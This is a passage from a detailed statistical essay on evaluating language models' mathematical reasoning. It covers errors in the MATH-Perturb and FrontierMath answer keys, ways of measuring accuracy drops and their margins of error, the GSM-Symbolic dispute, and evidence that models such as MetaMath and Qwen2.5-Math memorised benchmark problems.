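The other 484 variants passed because o1-mini agreed with the annotators. Agreement is usually good evidence because two independent solvers rarely make the same random slip, but a hard variant can lead both to the same mistake. In the rounding problem, anyone who carries over the rule for even and odd numbers will answer 7 instead of 10. If both annotators had done so (they did not), a model that made the same mistake would have matched the key, and no one would have rechecked the variant. The changed-answer rule would not have caught the error either,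 because 7 also differs from the original answer, 5.

Errors of this kind would also distort comparisons between models, because o1-mini would get credit for wrong answers and models that got those problems right would be marked wrong. The check is therefore weakest where people and models are both likely to use the old method, which is the situation hard variants are meant to create.

Expert review can miss many errors in a benchmark. The research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in 2024, with original problems contributed by more than 60 professional mathematicians. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that experts had reviewed every problem, but that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20.

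In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and began a full human review. Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

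The benchmark had grown between the two estimates, so the error rates do not describe exactly the same problems. Still, 42% is about eight times the earlier estimate. The rate for MATH-Perturb is probably far lower, because its annotators were editing school contest problems that came with worked solutions, while a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist hours. But the FrontierMath case shows that a second expert reading can miss most of the errors, so approval by two annotators is not enough to establish that an answer is correct.

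Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrections generally raised scores but left the ranking of models largely unchanged. That is reassuring for readers who only want to know which model is best, but a perturbation test depends on the difference between a model's scores on two sets of problems, and that difference shifts when one set has more incorrect answer keys than the other.

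Short search programs, which the models were not allowed to run, could verify the stored answers to many of the variants without depending on anyone's choice of method. For the round table problem, a program can list all 720 ordered choices of three presenters and count the 20 that qualify.

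## Running the models and measuring the drop

A model attempts all three problems in each of the 279 triples, 837 in total. The accuracy drop is the difference between two scores, and the test conditions, the choice of scores and chance can each change it by several points.

### Test conditions

Huang and colleagues asked the models for chain-of-thought answers and gave them no in-context examples, which are solved problems placed before the question in the prompt. An example would give the model a method, and the test is meant to show which method it uses without help.

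Banning models from running code keeps them from solving problems by brute force. The ban works less well for reasoning models, because they can try cases one by one in the long working they write before answering.

The limit on tokens (words or pieces of words) also needs to be high enough for long working. Huang and colleagues allowed up to 65,536 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 and 32,768 for QwQ-32B, both later additions to their leaderboard. A model that hits its limit may never reach a final answer, and if this happens more often on hard variants, it inflates the drop. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on the 5,000 MATH test problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and it reached the limit on 534 of them. Its error rate was 49.4% without those problems and would have been 54.8% with them counted as wrong.

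The marking program in MATH-Perturb first puts the model's answer and the stored one into a standard format, then uses SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, to check whether they are equal. An answer of 2/72 therefore counts as 1/36. The checker Gulati and Wunder used for MATH is stricter and treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. A strict checker could inflate the drop if hard variants tend to have more complicated answers, which can be written in more ways.

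### Which scores to subtract

The abstract of MATH-Perturb gives drops of 16.49% for o1-mini and 12.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model from Google. These figures are accuracy on the simple variants minus accuracy on the hard ones, in percentage points. The abstract does not name the baseline, so a reader could easily assume it was the original problems. Measured from the original problems, the drops are 15.78 and 14.33 points.

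| Subtraction | o1-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | MetaMath-13B | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original minus simple | −0.71 | 1.43 | 13.62 | Dependence on the published versions of the problems |
| Simple minus hard | 16.49 | 12.90 | 1.80 | The effect of defeating the old method, plus any extra difficulty |
| Original minus hard | 15.78 | 14.33 | 15.42 | Both effects together |

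MetaMath-13B, an open model trained for mathematics, and o1-mini drop by almost the same amount from the original to the hard problems. But nearly all of MetaMath's drop already appears on the simple variants, where the old method still works, while o1-mini's score does not fall on them. The comparison therefore depends on whether the drop is measured from the original problems or the simple variants.

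The drop from simple to hard variants is the better measure of method memorisation. The annotators wrote both sets of variants, so neither has been on the web for years, unlike the original problems. The set from which the drop is measured also affects comparisons between models. o1-mini solved 219 hard variants and Gemini solved 218, so the difference between their headline drops comes almost entirely from the simple variants, of which o1-mini solved 265 and Gemini 254.

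### Points or percentages

A relative drop is the absolute drop in percentage points divided by the starting score, and the two measures can rank models differently. The comparison here is between o1-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model from Microsoft.

| | o1-mini | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Simple variants solved | 265 | 80 |
| Hard variants solved | 219 | 40 |
| Absolute drop | 16.5 points | 14.3 points |
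| Relative drop | 17% | 50% |
| Errors, simple to hard | 14 to 60 | 199 to 239 |

o1-mini has the larger absolute drop, but Phi-3.5-mini solved only half as many hard variants as simple ones. Count errors instead and o1-mini looks worse again, since its errors more than quadrupled while Phi-3.5-mini's rose by a fifth.

Absolute drops make weak models look more robust than they are, because a model that solves 29% of the simple variants cannot fall by more than 29 points. A test of method memorisation should measure the share of a model's successes that disappears when the method changes, and the relative drop is closer to this. However, the relative drop is unstable at low scores. MetaMath solved 21 simple variants and 16 hard ones, so its relative drop of 24% reflects a difference of only five problems.

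Comparing models with very different starting scores is risky on any measure, because a small drop may only mean that a model finds the whole subject easy. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six datasets, using 24 prompt set-ups that should not have affected the answers. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in how consistently the models answered. They did not change the content of the questions, so the result may not carry over to hard perturbations.

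### Margins of error

Huang and colleagues give no margins of error for their main scores. The margins in this section are new calculations from the published figures, based on treating the 279 triples as a sample of all the triples that annotators could have written in the same way.

An accuracy of p on n problems has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For o1-mini, this is 1.31 points on the simple variants and 2.46 on the hard ones. If the two sets were independent, the standard error of the drop would be √(1.31² + 2.46²) = 2.79 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin, so the drop is 16.5 ± 5.5 points. Chance in the selection of problems is very unlikely to explain this drop. But the 3.6-point gap between the headline drops of o1-mini and Gemini has a margin of about 8 points, so it is not evidence that o1-mini relies more on memorised methods than Gemini does.

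Smaller drops are harder to establish. GPT-4o scored 67.03% on the original problems and 62.01% on the simple variants. The same calculation gives a drop of 5.0 ± 7.9 points, which is compatible with no drop.

The sets are not independent, though, because each variant has its own original, and a model that solves one will usually solve the other. A paired analysis compares the two results within each triple, so differences in difficulty between triples largely cancel out. McNemar's test does this using only the triples where the result changed.

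The test requires a record of which problems the model solved in each version. Huang and colleagues publish counts from which we can work out GPT-4o's paired results. The model solved 187 original problems and 173 simple variants, and at least one of the two in 207 triples. It therefore solved both in 187 + 173 − 207 = 153 triples, only the original in 34 and only the simple variant in 20. It solved neither in the other 72, which do not affect the test.

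If the edits made no difference, each of the 54 changes would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least as uneven as 34 to 20 would occur about 8% of the time. With b losses and c gains, the paired standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, which gives a drop of 5.0 ± 5.1 points at 95% confidence. The margin is a third smaller than before, but the result is still inconclusive. A benchmark would need about 600 triples to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point drop when results change this often.

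We cannot exactly pair results on the simple and hard variants from the published counts, because they group success on the original with success on the simple variant. We can only place o1-mini's paired margin between 4.5 and 5.4 points. Publishing each model's result on every problem would remove this uncertainty.

### One answer or several

Every main score in MATH-Perturb corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 279, which is consistent with each model answering each problem once. Models usually generate text partly at random, so a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. For example, o1-mini solved the hard rounding variant in 15 of 20 trials.

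Suppose a model has a 75% chance of solving a problem and the same chance of solving its variant. If it tries each once, it will solve exactly one of them 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), even though the edit made no difference. Chance probably explains some of GPT-4o's 54 changes. A researcher can estimate how many by running the original problems twice and counting the results that change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this sort, which compares two samples from the same model.

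Averaging over several answers reduces this noise. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), it cuts the error of a paired comparison on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, from 4 points to 1 or 2. But averaging cannot remove the uncertainty from having only 279 triples.

Another option is greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. This makes results more repeatable, but the single answer may not be typical. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends resampling answers and advises against changing the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, just to reduce variance.

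Huang and colleagues did sample repeatedly from three models, taking 8 answers per problem from o1-mini and 64 from each of two small open models. They report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. With N answers, of which c are right, it is

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from N. If 2 of 8 answers are right, pass@1 is 25% but pass@4 is 79%. A high pass@4 could therefore hide a model that misapplies an old method three times out of four. They also report majority voting, which can have the opposite effect: if the old method produces the most common answer, the vote will usually be wrong. Average accuracy over many answers is a better guide to how often a model falls back on the old method.

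### Many variants of one template

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each, or 5,000 problems in total. A model that misreads one variant of a template will probably misread others, so the 5,000 results are not independent.

If results on two variants of the same template have a correlation of ρ, then m variants of each of T templates are worth about

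Tm/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent problems. With ρ = 0.5 (a figure chosen for illustration), the 5,000 variants are worth 196. Generating 1,000 variants per template instead of 50 would raise this only to 200.

Gulati and Wunder ran into this limit when they tested a detector of wrong answers on fresh variants of GSM8K questions. The detector's score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking, and the margins of error for its change on the new variants were roughly ±0.1. They had 100 templates, and they point out that narrowing the margins would take more templates rather than more variants of each.

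Researchers usually correct for this by calculating "clustered" standard errors, which treat each template as one unit, or by resampling whole templates. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, cites work in which clustered errors were more than three times as large as the uncorrected ones.

### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

Most of the 25 models in GSM-Symbolic scored lower on the variants than on the 100 original questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that models copy reasoning steps from their training data. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov reanalysed the published scores in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR.

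Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the 50 versions of each template as 50 separate tests of 100 questions, and found it notable that a model's score varied between these tests. Ivanova and colleagues reply that chance alone produces such variation. Phi-3.5-mini, for instance, averaged 82.1% with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. If it had an 82.1% chance of answering each question correctly, the expected standard deviation would be 3.8 points.

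They then tested each model's change in score with Fisher's exact test, which treats the original questions and the variants as independent. They could not pair the questions because they had no results for individual templates. Three models did significantly worse on the variants (Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2), one did significantly better (Llama3-8b), and the other 21 showed no significant difference. With only 100 original questions, the test can easily miss a real drop. Phi-3.5-mini fell by 5.9 points, but the margin of error on its original score alone is 6.4 points.

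Ivanova and colleagues also looked for a trend across models, using seven from different families because related models tend to make similar errors. The drop was significant at the 5% level with the largest model in each family (p = 0.047) but not with the smallest (p = 0.078). They call this weak evidence of a decline.

Even a real decline might have little to do with reasoning. In GSM-Symbolic's example template, the total number of toys ranges from 100 to 500, while the original question has 62. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums in this template right 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% if the numbers were closer to the originals.

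In an updated version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a question should solve every version that changes only the names, so a model's success should not be treated as a weighted coin toss. They add a one-sample t-test, which finds significant differences for most models.

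That test is not conclusive, because it treats the score on the original questions as exact. For Phi-3.5-mini, it compares 88.0% with an average over 50 sets. The standard error of that average is only about 0.5 points, so the 5.9-point drop looks very large by comparison. But the original questions are themselves one set of 100. Compared with the spread of the individual sets, 88.0% is 1.75 standard deviations above the average, which is high but not extraordinary.

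In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models, which gave them the data for a better test. Their statistical model gives each template its own baseline difficulty, and they resampled whole templates 2,000 times. Before any correction for testing 20 models, eight changed significantly, including Phi-3.5-mini, whose change was not significant under Fisher's test.

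Gemma-7b was not among the eight, and its earlier result may be a copying error. The GSM-Symbolic paper lists the same variant score for Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version, 25.6% with a standard deviation of 3.25, although they scored 50% and 33% on the original questions. Llama3-8b also has the same variant score as its instruction-tuned version, so the one significant improvement that Ivanova and colleagues found is doubtful too.

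Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers than the original questions. Once they controlled for number size, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. All the models they tested have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and stronger ones may handle the larger numbers without trouble. A simple perturbation can therefore lower a small model's score just by making the arithmetic harder.

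## What results on simple perturbations show

Published drops in performance on simple perturbations range from zero to 80%, partly because researchers ran their tests and counted the results differently, and partly because the models really do differ. The clearest sign of memorised answers comes from comparing problems that developers openly train on with problems they are supposed to keep out of training.

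### Early results, from 2024

The best-known early tests appeared in 2024 and cover models that newer ones have long since replaced. Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, reported the largest drops in accuracy. They created Functional MATH by rewriting 2,060 of the 5,000 MATH test problems as short programs, and used each program to generate three variants. In one original problem, the letters of SIXTEEN are arranged at random, and the solver has to find the probability that the two E's are not adjacent. The answer is 5/7, or (n − 2)/n for a string of n letters with two E's. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of its three variants.

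GPT-4 solved 1,299 of the original problems, or 26% of the test split. When a problem counted only if the model also solved all three of its variants, GPT-4's total fell to 541, a relative drop of 58%. This was the smallest drop of any model tested, and the largest was 80%.

This counting rule produces a drop even without memorisation. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving any version of a problem. It will solve all three variants of only 51% of the problems it originally got right, a relative drop of 49%. With a single variant, the drop would be only 20%. Srivastava and colleagues found that one variant already gave nearly the full drop, which suggests that chance was not the main cause.

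The count also makes GPT-4 look better than it should, because 239 of the 541 problems it still solved were left unchanged when the researchers could not find a way to vary them. Of the roughly 1,060 originally solved problems that did change, GPT-4 still solved 302, a drop of about 72%.

Recall is only one possible reason for drops this large. The models had to answer without chain-of-thought, so they could not write out the calculations that the new numbers required. Srivastava and colleagues warn that better prompting would probably shrink the drops, and that their programs occasionally produced numbers with ten or more digits.

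Some variants may also have been faulty. One original problem has two spinners with numbered sections and asks for the probability that the product of the two results is a two-digit even number. The program that generates its variants can give the first spinner more than four numbers, while the text still says it has four sections. GPT-4 replied "no solution" to all three variants, and Srivastava and colleagues concluded that its correct answer to the original had been spurious. They may be right, but "no solution" would also be a reasonable reply to a contradictory question.

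Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, instead of editing existing ones. Problems in the new set, GSM1k, therefore can't be paired with originals, but the researchers checked unusually well whether the two sets were similarly difficult. People who had not seen either set solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. Others tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five and succeeded 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

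The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and most Mistral models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the GPT, Gemini and Claude models lost little or nothing. Even models with large drops could do a good deal of arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

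Zhang and colleagues then looked for signs that the models had seen GSM8K in training. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of its test problems tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral-based model, gave the text a fairly low probability but had one of the largest drops. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their published training data but hardly dropped. Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark indirectly, by collecting training data that resembles it or by releasing whichever version scores best on it.

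In GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues changed names and numbers separately. Scores stayed close to the original scores when only the names changed and fell further when the numbers changed. This fits answer memorisation, because a stored answer is still correct after a change of name, but it fits trouble with arithmetic equally well.

The size of these drops also depends on the prompt. Długosz and colleagues took the eight models whose scores had changed significantly and tried four other prompts. Two reworded the worked examples, and two asked for a Python function so that a computer would do the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the change was no longer significant with any of the new prompts. Some of the changes would have lost significance by chance, since the researchers had picked these models for their significant results. Still, a drop that depends on the prompt is weak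 evidence of a general inability to reason.

### Small drops in MATH-Perturb

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, most of which lost few or no points on simple variants of the original problems. The median drop was 1.6 points. Twelve models did worse on the variants, three had the same score and three did better. MetaMath-13B lost 13.6 points, and no other model lost more than 7.2.

Huang and colleagues take the contrast with Functional MATH as a sign of progress, but some of the contrast comes from the counting rule. GPT-4o solved 187 original problems and 173 simple variants, a relative drop of 7%. If a problem counted only when the model solved both versions, as in Functional MATH, its score would fall from 187 to 153, or by 18%. That is still far less than the 58% drop in Functional MATH, even though most of that drop appeared with only one variant per problem. Better models probably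 explain part of the remaining difference, but chain-of-thought prompts and numbers that a person had checked might also contribute.

### Training problems and test problems

The training and test splits of MATH provide a natural experiment, since developers are supposed to train only on the training split. The table gives accuracy in per cent for seven of the models. The "Gap" columns show the training score minus the test score.

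| Model | Originals: training | Originals: test | Gap | Simple variants: training | Simple variants: test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3 | 5.2 | 27.1 | 7.3 | 7.8 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 24.4 | 20.8 | 35.4 | 26.1 | 9.3 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 51.2 | 33.0 | 18.2 | 44.5 | 33.9 | 10.6 |
| Mathstral-7B | 43.3 | 27.0 | 16.3 | 42.1 | 27.8 | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 42.7 | 29.6 | 13.1 | 35.4 | 30.4 | 4.9 |
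| GPT-4o | 68.9 | 64.4 | 4.6 | 61.0 | 63.5 | −2.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.9 | 94.8 | −0.9 | 93.3 | 97.4 | −4.1 |

MetaMath-13B solved 53 of the 164 training problems but only 6 of the 115 test problems. It lost this advantage on the simple variants, doing no better on variants of training problems than on variants of test problems. If the training problems were easier, their variants should have been easier too. Harder variants can't explain the loss either, because MetaMath's score on the test problems rose slightly after the edits. Stored answers would produce this pattern, because they are wrong once the answer changes.

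MetaMath's accuracy fell by 25.0 points on the training problems and rose by 2.6 on the test problems, a difference of 27.6 points. If we treat the four scores as independent, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B gives 11.5 ± 15.4 points, which is in the same direction but is not conclusive on its own. A paired analysis would narrow the margin.

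The pattern also holds on average across all 18 models. The mean drop from originals to simple variants was 4.2 points for training problems and 0.1 for test problems. Without MetaMath, the mean drop on training problems was still 3.0 points.

By contrast, Mathstral-7B scored 16 points higher on the training originals than on the test originals, and it kept nearly all of this advantage on the simple variants. Stored answers cannot explain the advantage on the variants. Models such as o1-mini did no better on the training problems than on the test problems, so the training problems do not seem to be easier in general. Mathstral may have learned methods from them that still worked after the numbers changed. Training sets are meant to teach methods, but the result does not show whether Mathstral checks that a method fits a problem before using it.

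The comparison between splits can also miss memorisation, because it assumes that the model has not seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 59.1% on the training originals and 58.3% on the test originals. Its score fell by 9 points on variants of the training problems and by 4 on variants of the test problems. A gap as small as the one on the originals could mean that a model has memorised both splits or neither.

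### Finishing a problem from its opening words

There is direct evidence of memorisation in the Qwen2.5 models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues gave models the first part of each problem in MATH-500, a sample of 500 test problems, and let them continue. One prompt was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word with "it true that 2^24 is a perfect nth power?" and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question.

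Given only the first 60% of each problem's text, the specialised model Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems exactly and correctly answered 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Given only the first 40%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completed 39.2% exactly.

A model might be able to predict part of a well-written problem without having seen it, so the test needs a control. Wu and colleagues used LiveMathBench, whose problems were newer than the model. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of them and answered 2% correctly. It completed 20% of the 2024 AIME problems but none of those from 2025. A model that was just good at guessing how problems continue would not lose this ability from one year's contest to the next.

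This finding undermined some surprising claims about reinforcement learning. Normally, a model earns a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Several groups had reported that Qwen models improved on mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards were random or wrong. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect on MATH-500, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved noticeably when a simulated coin toss decided its rewards, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not.

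Much of the gain came from overcoming a problem with the prompt format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B does worse when the prompt uses the official chat format, and training largely restored the score it could already reach without it. To test whether the rest came from memorised problems, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic expressions, which the model could not have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy on these. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly made the model worse.

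Wu and colleagues conclude that the earlier results are explained by contamination and not by Qwen's strength in mathematics. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because long arithmetic expressions differ from contest problems in more than their novelty. Simple variants of the MATH-500 problems would be a closer comparison, since they need the same mathematics but have different answers.

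### Irrelevant sentences and new numbers

Results from 2025 and 2026 show smaller drops for the stronger models, though not for every kind of edit. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scored 1.3 points lower on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems than on their originals. It solved the original but failed the altered version for only 1.8% of the problems. Two methods that let the model run code did not make it more robust.

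Adding irrelevant material can lower performance more. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found drops of up to 65% after adding a single clause that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the extra words or the extra numbers caused the drops. They left each problem's own numbers unchanged and inserted unrelated sentences, some without numbers ("He keeps running to exercise") and some with them ("He runs 60 meters each sprint").

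The numbers caused most of the drop in accuracy. The table shows accuracy in per cent on GSM8K, with either one sentence inserted or twice as many inserted as the original problem contained.

| Model | Original | One sentence, no number | One sentence with numbers | Many sentences, no numbers | Many sentences with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 93.9 |
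| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2 | 96.5 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 94.1 | 94.0 | 84.5 | 90.2 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 | 39.6 | 12.0 |

o3's score on the 2025 AIME fell from 88.7% to 80.7% when the problems included many numerical sentences. The contest has only 30 problems, so the drop amounts to between two and three of them.

Models' tendency to treat every number in a school problem as relevant explains these results better than stored answers do. The answer to each problem stayed the same, so a model that had memorised a problem could have repeated its stored answer and been right. In one example, o3 correctly worked out that Scotland had 44 unmanned ruined castles. It then added up a payment plan and counted paintball guns, because the problem included sentences about them taken from other questions.

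Sun and colleagues also deleted the final sentence of each GSM8K problem, which usually contains the question. The models still gave the expected answer between 20% and 37% of the time, and the researchers suggest that the models may have remembered it. But the missing question is often easy to guess. If Josh buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%, most readers would expect a question about his profit. Wu and colleagues were able to rule out such guesswork by repeating their test on new problems. A similar control here, perhaps with GSM1k problems, would show how much of the 20% to 37% came from memory.

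Barker and colleagues also report large drops, using an automatic procedure that replaces the numbers in a question. On 732 GSM8K variants, the drops were 12.2 points for GPT-OSS (120B), 19.4 for DeepSeek-R1 (70B) and 25.8 for Gemma4 (31B). All three are measured from an assumed score of 100%. This makes some sense for GPT-OSS, because the procedure used only questions it had already solved, but the other two models had not solved all of them.

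DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.0% and Gemma4 scored 81.4% on the full set of 2,000 original GSM8K questions. Relative to these scores, the drops are about 2 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 points for Gemma4. The 732 questions were probably easier than average, so the true drops probably lie between these figures and the published ones.

The starting scores also look suspiciously low. Gemma4 (31B) scored no higher on GSM8K than Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model from 2024, scored in Sun and colleagues' tests. Barker and colleagues acknowledge that their program may have marked unfinished or unreadable responses as wrong.

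The same models lost at most 3.4 points on variants from MAWPS and MultiArith, which are also public. If memorised answers were the main cause of the GSM8K drops, we might expect similar drops on these benchmarks. GSM8K questions are longer, so a model has more chances to make a mistake and the rewriting procedure has more chances to introduce an error.

### The average variant and the worst one

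Most tests report average accuracy across variants, but a model with a high average may still fail on particular combinations of names and numbers. Mondorf and colleagues searched for such combinations in the GSM-Symbolic templates, using models from 2024. They started from one variant and repeatedly swapped a name or number for one that seemed harder for the model.

Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy was 9.0% lower across all the variants that the search tried than on the original GSM8K problems, but only 2.2% lower on the same number of random variants. For Llama-3.2-3B, the drops were 17.6% and 9.7%. Llama-3.1-70B had the smallest drop on the search's variants, 2.3%, but solved only 42% of the hardest 5% of them.

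A random sample gives a fair estimate of how often a model fails on ordinary variants, while the search shows how bad the failures can get but not why they happen. The models mostly made small arithmetic mistakes on moderately difficult variants, and their working was often badly wrong on the most difficult ones.

Training can reduce this fragility. Mondorf and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on difficult variants that it had failed, and its accuracy on templates outside the training set rose from 69% to 83%. Since those templates were new, the model must have learned something more general than the answers to its training problems.

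In the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, Štefánik and colleagues ask whether entrants can detect this kind of fragility from a model's internals. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solved it, and a type of edit, such as rephrasing or typing errors. They then predict whether the model will still solve most of the edited versions.

Before the competition, the organisers tested two simple methods on a small open reasoning model from DeepSeek. The first predicted robustness from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and was right 58% of the time, with a margin of error of 7.5 points. The second used signs of confidence as the model wrote out its working and was right 69% of the time, with a margin of 10 points. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the first method is barely better than guessing. The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026.

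The organisers' appendix reports large drops in accuracy for recent models. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the triangle problem described earlier, AIMO problem 480182, fell from 100% to 60% after a rephrasing. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 60% to 30% on another problem when the organisers added typing errors. Every figure is a multiple of 10%, which may mean that each comes from ten attempts. If so, chance alone would produce a difference as large as GPT-5.2's about 9% of the time and one as large as Gemini's about 37% of the time. These are also single problems chosen as examples, so they illustrate the kind of failure the organisers are looking for but are weak evidence of how often it occurs.

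### What a stable score leaves open

A drop in accuracy on simple variants does not by itself establish recall, because awkward arithmetic or a harder instance of the same problem can also cause one. MetaMath's drop is convincing evidence of recall because it occurred only on the problems the model could have trained on.

The lack of a drop is also easy to over-interpret, because a model may have stored many answers and still be able to work out new ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could recite more than half of the MATH-500 problems, yet its instruction-tuned version lost only 7 points on simple variants. Zhang and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in the strongest models. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model in their study without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone. More probably, Mistral Large had been trained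 on the problems but was also good enough at arithmetic to solve the new ones.

Simple variants are even less useful for detecting method memorisation. Take the rounding equation ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2, whose solution is n = 5. A model could have learned to double the right-hand side and add 1. That rule correctly gives 7 when the right-hand side is 3 and 21 when it is 10. The model could solve fifty such variants without working out why the rule holds. When the right-hand side is 0, it would then answer 1 and miss the even numbers, all of which are also solutions.

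## Scores on hard perturbations

All 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested scored lower on the hard variants than on the simple ones, by a median of 18.1 points. The median drop from the original problems to the simple variants was only 1.6 points. Nearly all the models date from 2024. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of them, and the last column shows the drop from simple to hard divided by the simple score.

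| Model | Original | Simple | Hard | Drop, simple to hard (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 16.5 | 17% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 12.9 | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 22.6 | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 19.7 | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 | 24.4 | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 21.5 | 68% |

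Huang and colleagues repeat the headline drops for o1-mini and Gemini in the abstract of their paper, published in July 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. In the introduction, they give a range of 10% to 25%. The drops for 17 of the 18 models fall within that range if we measure from the simple variants. Measured from the original problems, the drops range from 5.4 points for MAmmoTH2-8B, which solved few problems of any kind, to 31.5 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

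Weaker models generally lost a larger share of their successes. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, solved 88 simple variants but only 28 hard ones.

### Which versions each model solved

A failure on a hard variant is more informative if the model can solve an easier version of the same problem. Huang and colleagues therefore sorted the 279 triples by whether the model solved at least one of the easier versions (the original and the simple variant) and whether it solved the hard variant. The table gives the number of triples in each of the four resulting groups.

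| Model | Easier and hard both solved (Case I) | Nothing solved (Case II) | Only the hard variant solved (Case III) | Easier solved, hard failed (Case IV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 218 | 4 | 1 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 212 | 5 | 6 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 56 | 16 | 113 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88 | 56 | 20 | 115 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 61 | 70 | 15 | 133 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21 | 137 | 7 | 114 |

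Method memorisation should appear in Case IV, where the model could solve the familiar problem but not the altered one. Of o1-mini's 60 failures on hard variants, 56 are in Case IV. Llama-3.1-8B failed 251 hard variants, but in 137 of those triples it solved none of the three problems. More than half of its failures are therefore not evidence that it misapplied a method, because it showed no sign of having a working one.

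In triples where the model solved an easier version, Llama failed 84% of the hard variants, GPT-4o failed 55% and o1-mini failed 20%. The raw Case IV counts don't show the difference between Llama and GPT-4o because they are almost identical, at 114 for Llama and 113 for GPT-4o.

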